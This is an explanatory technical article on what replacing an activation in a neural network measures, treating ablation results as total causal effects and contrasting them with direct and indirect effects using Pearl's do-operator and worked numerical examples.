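# Ablation effects as total causal effects: what replacing an activation measures in a neural network

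## What is measured when an activation is replaced?

Ablation measures how much one component of a neural network affects the network's output. A component is any part whose output can be overwritten, from a single neuron to a whole layer, and the vector of numbers it outputs is its activation. A researcher runs a trained network on an input, runs it again on the same input with the component's activation replaced by another vector, called the reference value, and compares the two results.

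Neuroscientists reasoned this way long before anyone ablated neural networks. Patient H.M. had severe trouble forming new memories after losing part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. From his case, Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* counts such findings as causal evidence, but cautions that researchers can't rule out problems that predate the damage. The inference is stronger when researchers find what *Methods matter* calls a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but spares B, and damage to another area does the reverse.

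That reservation does not apply to an artificial network, because the intact network can run on the same input and serve as its own control. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe the difficulties as almost the opposite of the usual ones. Researchers know every parameter, can read every internal value and can intervene as often as they like, but the parameters have no obvious meaning. In 2016, Veit and colleagues removed layers from image classifiers and found that layers often did not depend on one another. By 2020, Leavitt and Morcos were proposing ablation as a gold standard of evidence about what happens inside networks.

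People replace activations in the hope of learning which components of a network contributed to a particular answer. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The method also has more practical uses. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) switches off stretches of a language model to find the layers that contribute most to factual words, then trains a small auxiliary model to estimate that contribution while the language model generates text.

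### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer then adds two more vectors to it:

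$$z_l = z_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $z_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of that layer's attention part and $m_l$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Papers often call these parts layers too, as in "attention layer 18". Only attention moves information between positions. At each position, it takes a weighted mix of information from only that position and earlier ones. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and $a_l$ is the sum of their outputs. The MLP works on each position separately, passing the vector through a matrix, a simple non-linear function and a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are its neurons.

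The order within a layer matters for ablation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the common design, in which attention reads a normalised copy of $z_{l-1}$ and the MLP then reads a normalised copy of $z_{l-1} + a_l$. Replacing the attention output therefore changes the input of the MLP in the same layer. (McGrath and colleagues print the MLP as a function of $z_{l-1}$ alone, but they also state that MLP layers follow attention layers in their model, and they count the MLP of the same layer as downstream.)

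After the last layer $L$, the network normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\pi = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z_L)\,W_U$$

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned factor. The matrix has one column per vocabulary token, so a token's logit is the dot product of its column with the normalised stream. Layers only add to the stream, so $z_L$ is the starting vector plus every attention and MLP output. A component can affect the logits through its own term in that sum or by changing what later components read. Ablation affects both routes. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates a component by multiplying its output by zero before it enters the stream, and contrasts this with rescaling only the component's own term in the logits, since ablation also removes the component's effect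 on all downstream layers.

### Two runs and a subtraction

Take the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It combines a subject and a relation from Counterfact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. McGrath and colleagues ran 1,209 such prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. To measure, say, attention layer 18, the procedure goes like this:

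1. Run the prompt with nothing replaced. This is the clean run. Record the logits at the final position, where the token is "of", and note which token scores highest. For this prompt it should be "baseball".
2. Start the same prompt again. Layers 1 to 17 compute exactly what they computed before.
3. At layer 18, throw away the attention output at the final position and write the reference value there instead. This could be a vector of zeros, an average, or the output of the same layer on some other prompt.
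4. Let everything downstream recompute. The MLP of layer 18 reads the altered stream, layer 19 reads the result, and so on up to a new set of logits.
5. Look up the new logit of "baseball", even if some other token now scores higher, and subtract the old one from it.

McGrath and colleagues did this for every attention and MLP layer, drawing reference values from 15 other prompts in the dataset. They call the result the ablation-based impact of a layer:

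$$\Delta_{\text{ablate},l} = \left[\hat\pi_t\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A_t^l = \tilde a_t^l)\big) - \hat\pi_t(x)\right]_i$$

The prompt is $x$, the final position is $t$, and $i$ is the top token of the clean run. $A_t^l$ is the attention output at layer $l$ and position $t$, and $\tilde a_t^l$ is the reference value. The notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$, borrowed from causal inference, marks a value that the researcher sets instead of letting the network compute it. The hat on $\hat\pi$ means that the logits are centred. McGrath and colleagues subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary from each logit.

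Centring is necessary because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Suppose a toy vocabulary has four tokens, with logits of 9 for "baseball", 6 for "football", 5 for "hockey" and 4 for "tennis". An ablation that changed these to 11, 8, 7 and 6 would raise the raw logit of "baseball" by 2 but leave every probability unchanged. Once the mean is subtracted, the logit of "baseball" is 3 both before and after the ablation, so the effect is zero. The centred effect is the change in one token's logit minus the average change over the whole vocabulary.

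A centred logit is still not a probability, and the two can move in opposite directions. If the ablation produced 10, 10, 3 and 1 instead, the centred logit of "baseball" would rise from 3 to 4, but its probability would fall from about 93% to about 50%, because "football" would now have the same logit. Centring compares the chosen token's logit with the average across the vocabulary, and most tokens in a real vocabulary are implausible continuations.

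The formula subtracts the clean run from the ablated run, so a layer that was raising the top token's logit gets a negative effect. If the centred logit drops from 12 to 9, for example, the effect is −3. A positive effect means that the layer was lowering the token's logit compared with the reference value. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) subtracts in the same order, so if downstream components don't compensate for the loss of a head, the logit changes by roughly minus the head's direct contribution.

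Other work uses the opposite sign. Meng and colleagues subtract the corrupted run from the clean one, and in *Look Before You Leap* a higher score means a greater contribution. McGrath and colleagues are a little inconsistent about the sign. They expected ablation to give a number at least as large as a second measure, which calculates a layer's contribution directly from its output and is positive for helpful layers. That expectation makes sense only for the size of the drop, without the minus sign.

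The sign of the effect also depends on which logit is measured. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain and replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change the classification. This large effect is positive because they measured the logit for the sound that the new activation came from.

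### What has to be fixed first

The statement "Layer 18 has an effect of −3" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the prompt, the reference value, the output measure or the token position. The term "layer 18" is also ambiguous.

Csordás and colleagues skip entire layers, which removes the attention and MLP outputs together. Others ablate a single head or treat several neighbouring layers as one component. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead restores clean activations in a corrupted run, using a window of layers at a time because any one layer has little effect alone.

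The choice of output measure can also change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, and scored the same experiments by both the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. The last token of the subject's name appeared much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Csordás and colleagues use a third kind of measure, the distance between the two runs' probability vectors, which has no sign and so cannot distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones.

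*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows that the effect of an ablation can depend on the prompt. GPT-2 completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the recipient's name. The experimenters found directions in one layer's activations that respond to particular names, and subtracted them one at a time. Subtracting a direction lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when the correct answer was the name that direction responds to, and had essentially no effect on other prompts. Averaged over a mixed set of sentences, each direction's effect would have looked close to zero.

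### One position or every position

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, specify a head's output by layer, head and position. The position matters because a layer produces a separate output at each token, and a researcher can overwrite one or all of them. It is easy to forget because the layer has only one set of weights.

McGrath and colleagues replace the activation only at the final token position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the residual streams at "Honus", "Wagner" and "plays" stay the same as in the clean run at every layer. Later attention at the final position can still read the same information from them. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* instead zeroes activations at every token position, so all the inputs to later layers are altered, and what those layers compute at the earlier tokens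 changes as well.

For factual prompts the difference is probably large. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements and restored clean activations piece by piece in GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the name raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at that token. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds the same two sites in all four models it examines: early-to-middle MLPs at the end of the subject, and late attention where the model predicts the answer. So a middle MLP might contribute to the answer on the Wagner prompt at "Wagner". Overwriting it at "of" would leave that contribution intact, so an effect near zero there would be no evidence that the layer had no part in the answer.

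How much the choice of positions matters seems to depend on the layer's depth. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B only at earlier tokens of maths problems and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had barely any effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. But when they skipped those same layers at every position, the output changed about as much as when they skipped early ones. These later layers appear to influence almost only the token they are processing, so ablating them at that token alone should have roughly the same effect on its output as ablating them at every token. There is no reason to expect this for layers in the first half.

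Measuring each position separately and adding up the results to avoid the choice can be misleading. As Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a component can have scores of opposite sign at different positions, which then cancel. They scored the connections between components in GPT-2 small with a gradient-based approximation, then ranked them by the sum of signed scores over positions and again by the sum of absolute values. Of the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used one method on different samples of the data.

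## What does the do-operator mean when the input is fixed and nothing is random?

The do-operator comes from fields such as medicine and economics, where researchers see only part of the system they study and the operator usually appears inside a probability. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes $P(Y=y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x))$ for how often an outcome $y$ would occur if everyone in a population received treatment $x$. An ablation on the Wagner prompt involves no population or randomness, but the operator still has an exact meaning because it is an operation on functions, and probability is needed only when something outside those functions varies.

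### A network as a structural causal model

McGrath and colleagues define a structural causal model as a tuple $\langle U, V, F, P(u) \rangle$. The exogenous variables $U$ get their values from outside the model. Each function in $F$ is deterministic and computes one of the endogenous variables $V$ from some of the other variables. The only source of randomness is $P(u)$, a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Fixing $U$ to a value $u$, called the context, therefore determines every endogenous variable.

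In a language model, the prompt is exogenous, and every attention output, MLP output, residual stream vector and logit is endogenous. The functions are the network's own operations with the trained weights built in. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the second variable's function takes the first as an input, so a network's causal graph is the same as its computation graph. This causal model describes only the network's computation. McGrath and colleagues state that they are not claiming that networks learn causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes.

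The intervention $\mathrm{do}(A = v)$ replaces the function that computes $A$ with a constant function that returns $v$. For attention layer 18 at the final position, the relevant part of the model changes from

$$a_{18} = \mathrm{Attn}_{18}(z_{17}), \qquad m_{18} = \mathrm{MLP}_{18}(z_{17} + a_{18})$$

to

$$a_{18} = \tilde a, \qquad m_{18} = \mathrm{MLP}_{18}(z_{17} + a_{18}).$$

(Normalisation is left out, and $z_{17}$ in the attention function stands for the stream at this position and all earlier ones.) The arrows into $a_{18}$ are gone because nothing earlier in the network can now affect it. *Causality, mediation and time* uses Pearl's word "surgery" for this operation, which removes the arrows pointing to one variable and changes nothing else in the system.

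"Nothing else" refers to functions. The function for $m_{18}$ is the same as before, but its input has changed, so its value and the values after it generally change too. Holding those later values fixed as well is a different experiment, which measures a direct effect. The reference value may come from another prompt, but it is a constant in the run where the researcher inserts it, because it doesn't depend on anything in that run.

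Some edits to an activation leave the arrows into it in place. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) calls setting a neuron to zero a hard intervention. Asiaee uses the term "soft intervention" for replacing a group of units' computation with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. Steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to an activation, is soft in this sense because the new activation is the old one plus a constant and so still varies with the prompt.

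### Setting a value and observing it

A small example shows why it matters who or what sets $a$. Suppose $x$ is 1 for prompts in French and 0 for prompts in English, and a dataset has equal numbers of both. One component's activation copies $x$, so $a = x$. The logit of a French word is $y = 2x + a$, where $2x$ stands for everything else in the network that responds to French.

| Prompt | $a$ in the clean run | $y$ in the clean run | $y$ under do($a=0$) | $y$ under do($a=1$) |
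|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, $x=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French, $x=1$ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A researcher who only records clean runs finds that $y$ is 3 whenever $a$ is 1 and 0 whenever $a$ is 0, a difference of 3. If the researcher instead changes $a$ from 0 to 1 directly, $y$ rises by 1 on both English and French prompts. The other 2 points come from $x$, a confounder, meaning a common cause of $a$ and $y$. Conditioning on $a = 1$ selects French prompts, along with everything else the network does with French, while setting $a$ to 1 leaves the prompt unchanged.

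The standard remedy for confounding is to compare cases that have the same value of the common cause. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for a graph in which $Z$ affects both $X$ and $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$$

With $x$ in the role of $Z$ and $a$ in the role of $X$, the formula requires the distribution of $y$ among English prompts on which $a$ is 1. No such prompts exist, so computing the conditional probability would mean dividing by zero, and collecting more clean runs would not help. The functions $y = 3x$, $y = 2x + a$ and $y = 3a$ all fit every clean run, but the effect of raising $a$ by 1 is 0 under the first, 1 under the second and 3 under the third.

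With the prompt fixed, each activation in a real network has only one value, the one the network computes, so we can't observe the same prompt with a different value. Replacing the activation is still a well-defined intervention, because the later functions accept any vector of the right size. Whether their output is informative when no input could have produced that vector depends on the choice of reference value.

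The same confounding affects probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about the insides of networks can generalise only if they use the language of causal inference. In one of their examples, an activation accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Earlier layers might encode something else that affects both the activation and the refusal, in which case changing the activation might have no effect on the refusal. They also cite Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property isn't correlated with the property's importance to the network's task.

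### What a known network removes

Pearl argues in the 2009 survey that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data can't test. An epidemiologist, for example, has to assume that no unmeasured habit affects both the treatment and the disease. A researcher studying a network on a fixed prompt doesn't need that kind of assumption. A confounder can bias the comparison only if it varies, but the prompt is the same in both runs and the researcher alone sets the value of $a$.

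Identification is also not a problem for ablation effects. In causal inference, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions are enough to determine it, and much of the theory is about which quantities qualify. An ablation effect is trivially identifiable because anyone with the weights can compute it.

There is also no noise within a prompt, because, as Asiaee notes, the activations and the output are deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. If the effect of layer 18 on the Wagner prompt is −3 for a given reference vector, rerunning the experiment will give −3 again, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A significance test doesn't apply to that single number because it has no sampling variation.

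We still don't know what the numbers mean. McGrath and colleagues consider even the right unit of analysis unclear. They used whole layers partly for this reason, but acknowledge that layers are probably too coarse.

### Where probability comes back

Most papers report an average over many prompts, and often over many reference values. Asiaee writes such a score as an expectation over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. The uncertainty in the score is sampling error, which comes from how researchers select prompts and reference values and would disappear if they could run all of them.

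The sampling error can be substantial. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that $\log(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ random draws are enough to estimate the mean to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, that is 738 draws for a margin of 0.05 and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. These figures cover the worst case, and scores that vary little need fewer draws. They apply only if the researcher fixes the number of draws in advance. A researcher who checks the average along the way and stops when it looks good needs a wider interval.

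Changing either distribution also changes what the average estimates. If a researcher notices failures on one type of prompt and then samples more of that type, the average will change unless they reweight the results. No single population of prompts is the correct one, so a reported average needs a description of its population.

Sampling text is another source of chance. The text so far determines the logits for the next token, but a chatbot usually picks the token at random according to the probabilities they give. McGrath and colleagues handle stochastic networks, such as diffusion models, by adding exogenous variables for the noise, and the same approach works here. The context is then the prompt together with the random draws. If a researcher saves the draws and reuses them in the ablated run, the generated text is again a deterministic function of the context. If each run uses fresh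 draws, two texts can diverge even with no ablation, so the researcher can learn very little about the component from one pair of texts.

### Is an ablation result interventional or counterfactual?

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Intervention concerns the result of an action, such as whether taking aspirin will cure my headache. Counterfactual questions concern a particular past case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the counterfactual level as the distribution of outcomes under treatment $x$ among units that actually received $x'$.

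In the 2018 paper, Pearl argues that experiments alone can't answer the retrospective questions, because researchers cannot take people who received a drug and re-run the experiment on them without it. The answer requires a structural model. The reasoning then has three steps, which Joshi and colleagues take from Pearl: abduction, action and prediction. They are easiest to follow in an equation that Pearl's 2009 survey borrows from the geneticist Sewall Wright,

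$$y = \beta x + u_Y,$$

where $x$ is the severity of a disease, $y$ is the severity of a symptom and $u_Y$ is everything else that affects the symptom. Let $\beta$ be 2, and take a patient with $x = 3$ and $y = 7$. How bad would her symptom have been if the disease had only reached severity 1?

1. Abduction uses what happened to infer the hidden background conditions. Here $u_Y = 7 - 2 \times 3 = 1$.
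2. Action sets the variable in question, so $x = 1$.
3. Prediction computes the outcome with the background conditions unchanged, which gives $y = 2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$.

If $u_Y$ averages zero across patients, setting everyone's disease severity to 1 would produce an average symptom of 2. That average correctly answers the interventional question but is wrong for this patient.

Joshi and colleagues apply the three steps to a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Activation patching, which replaces activations with ones from another run, carries out the action step, but in their view it lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction. They conclude that most interpretability claims that sound counterfactual are really interventional.

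For activations, this conclusion seems too strong. The abduction step infers the hidden conditions, beyond the recorded activations, that made the model answer "Paris". A deterministic network has none, because the context is the prompt, which the researcher typed in. The functions are the weights and the code, so the prediction step is the rest of the forward pass. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) says that a counterfactual about an individual case requires a fully specified causal model, and a trained network is about as fully specified as a causal model can be. Pearl's 2018 paper says that every structural equation model determines the truth value of every counterfactual sentence.

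The point can also be put in symbols. Suppose that on prompt $x$ the clean run gave activation $a'$ and output $y'$. The counterfactual question is about $P(y_a \mid a', y', x)$, the distribution of the output under activation $a$ given everything observed. But $a'$ and $y'$ are both functions of $x$, so they add no information once $x$ is known, and

$$P(y_a \mid a', y', x) = P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(a), x).$$

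The two levels give the same answer, which is a single value because nothing is random. Pearl writes this value as $Y_x(u)$ in his survey, meaning the value that $Y$ would take in individual $u$ if $X$ were $x$. The first term in the formula for the ablation effect is such a value, with the prompt as the individual.

Joshi and colleagues partly agree, but they are inconsistent. They classify activation patching and ablation as interventional, but they classify patching as counterfactual when it is used to find what would have happened on a given prompt had the activation been different. The same experiment can fit both categories, depending on whether the researcher reports the result for one prompt or an average. Their discussion of necessity has the same contrast. They describe the usual evidence as a change in the average output over a set of prompts, and say it remains to be shown that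 setting the components to zero would have changed the output on a particular prompt. A single ablation run on that prompt is enough to determine whether it would have.

Their warning does apply to averages, in which effects of opposite sign can cancel. A reader who sees only the mean can't recover the effect on any one prompt, but the researcher has the individual results used to compute it.

Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers, and whether anyone can construct tasks where the interventional and counterfactual answers provably differ. Sampling text is one such task. In the earlier example with a toy vocabulary of four sports, an ablation cut the probability of "baseball" from about 93% to about 50%. Suppose the program picks a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1, and picks "baseball" when the number is below that token's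 probability. The model wrote "baseball", and nobody saved the number. The counterfactual question is whether the model would still have written "baseball" after the ablation, with the same number.

The interventional answer is 50%, the chance of "baseball" on a fresh draw. For the counterfactual answer, we know the number must have been below 0.93. The token survives the ablation only if the number was also below 0.50, and the chance of that is 0.50/0.93, or about 54%. The difference is small, but abduction now changes the answer. The counterfactual answer also depends on how the program converts numbers into tokens. If it assigned the lowest numbers to "football" and the next range to "baseball", the probabilities would be the same but the counterfactual answer would be about 51%. Saving the random draws removes this problem, and measuring logits avoids it.

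### When the claim is about a concept

The argument that abduction is trivial relies on knowing the functions that connect the variables. Researchers know these functions when the variables are activation vectors. But people often want to make claims like "if the model had recognised this request as harmful, it would have refused", and the network's code doesn't define a variable for recognising harm. The weights don't specify how that concept maps to activations either, so somebody has to supply the map.

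The difficulty arises even when the network is completely known. Suppose all the positive texts in a dataset are film reviews, and all the negative ones are restaurant reviews. An activation with two coordinates is $(1,1)$ on the film reviews and $(0,0)$ on the restaurant reviews. The logit of "wonderful" is three times the first coordinate. What would this logit have been for a film review if the network had represented the review as negative?

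If sentiment is the first coordinate, the researcher should replace $(1,1)$ with $(0,1)$, which lowers the logit from 3 to 0. If sentiment is the second coordinate and the first tracks the topic, the replacement should be $(1,0)$, which leaves the logit at 3. The network gives an exact result for both replacements, but the researcher cannot tell from the data which one makes the review negative without changing its topic, because sentiment and topic always vary together. The French prompts had the same problem.

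So for a concept, only the prediction step remains trivial. Abduction requires reading the concept's value off an activation, and action requires choosing a vector that changes the concept and nothing else. Both depend on the map. Asiaee's framework for testing simplified explanations of a network needs two such maps, one that translates activations into the explanation's variables and another that translates interventions on those variables into interventions on the network. Asiaee treats the second map as part of the explanation under test. (The theory of causal abstraction is about when such maps are good ones.)

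Better data can help, since some positive restaurant reviews would show which coordinate follows sentiment. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts differing in several unknown concepts. Under certain conditions, it provably recovers those concepts, up to their order and scale. But it won't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

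Joshi and colleagues' argument is much stronger when applied to claims about concepts. They discuss steering vectors that reliably make a model refuse requests. Such a vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work just as well. If a model answered a harmful request, a researcher can search for an activation change that would have made it refuse, and confirm the effect with one run. That run doesn't establish that the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful.

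The same gap may explain some of what Joshi and colleagues found when they compared the wording of papers with their methods. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, they judged that 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, often because a paper had used patching and then written that a component "encodes" something. Language models did most of the rating and agreed only moderately on how strong the claims were, and the share falls to 47% if conventional phrases don't count. Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim. But a patching result can be a correct counterfactual about one prompt without supporting the word "encodes", which is about what an activation represents.

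The Eiffel Tower example involves both kinds of claim. If inserting the Colosseum activation at layer 5 changes the answer to "Rome", the model would have answered "Rome" on that prompt with that vector in place. But besides the city, the two activations may differ in whatever else the network has computed about the buildings by layer 5, such as their age or country. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that changing only the represented city would have changed the answer to "Rome".

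## Why is the result a total effect, and how does it differ from direct and indirect effects?

Causal inference already has a name for the number that an ablation produces. The total effect of changing a variable $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$ on an outcome $Y$, in context $u$, is

$$TE(z \to z', Y, u) = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z)).$$

Every variable downstream of $Z$ is free to respond in both terms. The definition contains two interventions, whereas an ablation compares one intervention with a clean run. McGrath and colleagues show in a few lines that the two come to the same thing. Let $Y$ be the centred logit of the top token $i$, let $u$ be the prompt $x$, and let $Z$ be an attention output $A$ with natural value $a$ and reference value $\tilde a$. Then

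$$\begin{aligned} TE(a \to \tilde a) &= \hat\pi_i(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A=\tilde a)) - \hat\pi_i(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A=a)) \\ &= \hat\pi_i(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A=\tilde a)) - \hat\pi_i(x) \\ &= \Delta_{\text{ablate}}. \end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition with the symbols filled in. The second line follows because the constant that replaces the function for $A$ equals what the function would have returned on this prompt, so the next MLP and everything after it receive the same inputs as before. On a different prompt, the constant would usually differ from the function's output, and the step would fail.

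Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) lists this principle as an axiom called composition, taken from Galles and Pearl. If $W$ has the value $w$ and $Y$ has the value $y$, then setting $W$ to $w$ leaves $Y$ at $y$, even when other interventions are already in place. Galles and Pearl proved in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) that composition is one of only two properties needed to characterise counterfactuals in models without feedback. The other is that a variable set to $x$ has the value $x$. A transformer's forward pass has no feedback, because each layer's input comes only from earlier layers.

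Epidemiologists disagree about whether the consistency rule, a principle closely related to composition, is an assumption, because a treatment can come in several versions with different side effects. Pearl argues in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that it is a theorem. The dispute hardly matters for a network, since writing numbers into memory is the only version of the treatment. Composition also gives researchers a quick test of their code. If they overwrite a component with its own clean activation and the logits change by more than rounding error, the code has a bug.

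### The direct effect

A total effect can combine opposing influences. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely a woman is to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a biological relationship that doesn't vary with such circumstances.

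To isolate the direct effect of a component, change its output and hold all the other components at their clean values:

$$DE(z \to z', Y, u) = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z', R=r)) - Y(u).$$

Here $R$ stands for the outputs of all the other components and $r$ for their values in the clean run. McGrath and colleagues define the frozen set more broadly, as every variable except $Z$ and $Y$. Taken literally, that set would include the residual stream, and freezing the stream after $Z$ would prevent the change from reaching the logits. Their algebra freezes only the attention and MLP outputs, which is what the definition requires.

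A component can have a direct effect on a prediction only if it writes to the stream at the position where the network makes that prediction. On the Wagner prompt, an MLP output at "Wagner" therefore has zero direct effect on the logits at "of", even if its total effect is large.

### Reading the direct effect from the clean run

Holding the other components still sounds like it requires another forward pass. It doesn't, because the logits are nearly a sum of separate contributions. If $e$ is the starting vector, then

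$$\pi = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)\Big)\,G\,W_U,$$

where $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the final stream and $G$ is a diagonal matrix of the learned scaling factors in RMSNorm. The only part of this formula that isn't linear in the component outputs is $\sigma$, which depends on all of them. If we freeze $\sigma$ at its clean value, each output $c$ adds its own term to the logits:

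$$u(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,c\,G\,W_U.$$

Computing this term is known as unembedding the component's output. When a researcher replaces $a$ with $\tilde a$ and nothing else moves, every other term cancels in the subtraction, leaving

$$DE(a \to \tilde a) = u(\tilde a)_i - u(a)_i.$$

The direct effect is therefore $u(\tilde a)_i - u(a)_i$, the reference value's unembedding score for token $i$ minus the component's. With a reference value of zero, this is exactly $-u(a)_i$. (McGrath and colleagues leave out the minus sign here too.) When the reference values are activations from other prompts, $u(\tilde a)_i$ should be small as long as those prompts don't also favour token $i$. In their experiments, it averaged about zero over the reference prompts but varied a lot between prompts.

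One clean run therefore gives the direct effect of every component, whereas each total effect needs a run of its own.

Freezing $\sigma$ can change the measured effect. Suppose the final stream has two entries, $(7, 1)$, and a token's logit is the first entry after normalisation. The root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so the logit is 1.4. One component supplied $(6, 0)$ of the stream, and removing it leaves $(1, 1)$. With $\sigma$ frozen at 5, the logit falls to 0.2, a direct effect of −1.2. But the root mean square of $(1, 1)$ is 1, so if the network recomputes $\sigma$, the logit is 1 and the drop is only 0.4. Recomputing $\sigma$ offset two thirds of the loss, even though no other component changed its output. Real streams have thousands of entries, and one component usually makes up a much smaller share of the total, so the discrepancy should usually be smaller. It is still present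 in every ordinary ablation, because the network recomputes $\sigma$.

### One ablation worked through

Consider a network with three components that write to the final position: an attention layer $A$, a later attention layer $B$, and an MLP $M$ after both. The letters stand for what each one contributes to the logit of "baseball", with $\sigma$ frozen, and the logit is their sum. In the clean run $A = 3$. The other two follow the rules

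$$B = 1 + \frac{3 - A}{3}, \qquad M = -0.25\,(A + B).$$

$B$ contributes more when $A$ contributes less, and $M$ cancels a quarter of what the attention layers have written. McGrath and colleagues found both behaviours in their Chinchilla model. We now set $A$ to 0.

| | Clean run | $A=0$, others held | $A=0$, others respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $M$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
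| Logit | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change from clean run | | −3 (direct effect) | −1.5 (total effect) |

The direct effect is −3, since $A$'s own term disappears and nothing replaces it. When the other components respond, $B$ rises by 1 and $M$ becomes less negative by 0.5. These changes compensate for 1.5 points, so the total effect is $-3 + 1.5 = -1.5$.

The compensation of 1.5 combines three routes. $B$ adds 1 to the logit. $M$ no longer cancels a quarter of the 3 from $A$, which adds 0.75. But $M$ also cancels a quarter of the 1 from $B$, which takes away 0.25. The sum is $1 + 0.75 - 0.25 = 1.5$.

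McGrath and colleagues measure compensation in the same way, by unembedding every downstream output before and after an ablation and summing the differences. When $\sigma$ is frozen, the direct effect plus this compensation equals the total effect, however complicated the downstream layers are, because the logit is a sum of terms and its change is the sum of their changes.

Unembedding $A$'s output gives a score of 3, while ablating $A$ lowers the logit by 1.5. Both results are correct because the score measures $A$'s direct contribution to the clean logit, while the drop measures how much lower the logit would have been on this prompt if $A$'s output were replaced with zeros.

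### Do direct and indirect effects add up to the total?

A researcher can isolate a direct effect by freezing everything else. There is no matching recipe for an indirect effect, because no choice of variables to freeze will block the direct connection from a component to the output. Pearl's solution is to leave the cause at its original value and give the other variables the values they would have had if the cause had changed:

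$$IE(z \to z', Y, u) = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z, R=r')) - Y(u),$$

where $r'$ is the value that $R$ takes under $\mathrm{do}(Z=z')$. In the example, this means keeping $A$ at 3 while setting $B$ to 2 and $M$ to −0.5. The logit is then 4.5, so the indirect effect is +1.5. It equals the compensation, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the logit is a plain sum. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug while holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the total effect is not zero, because the treated patient recovers.

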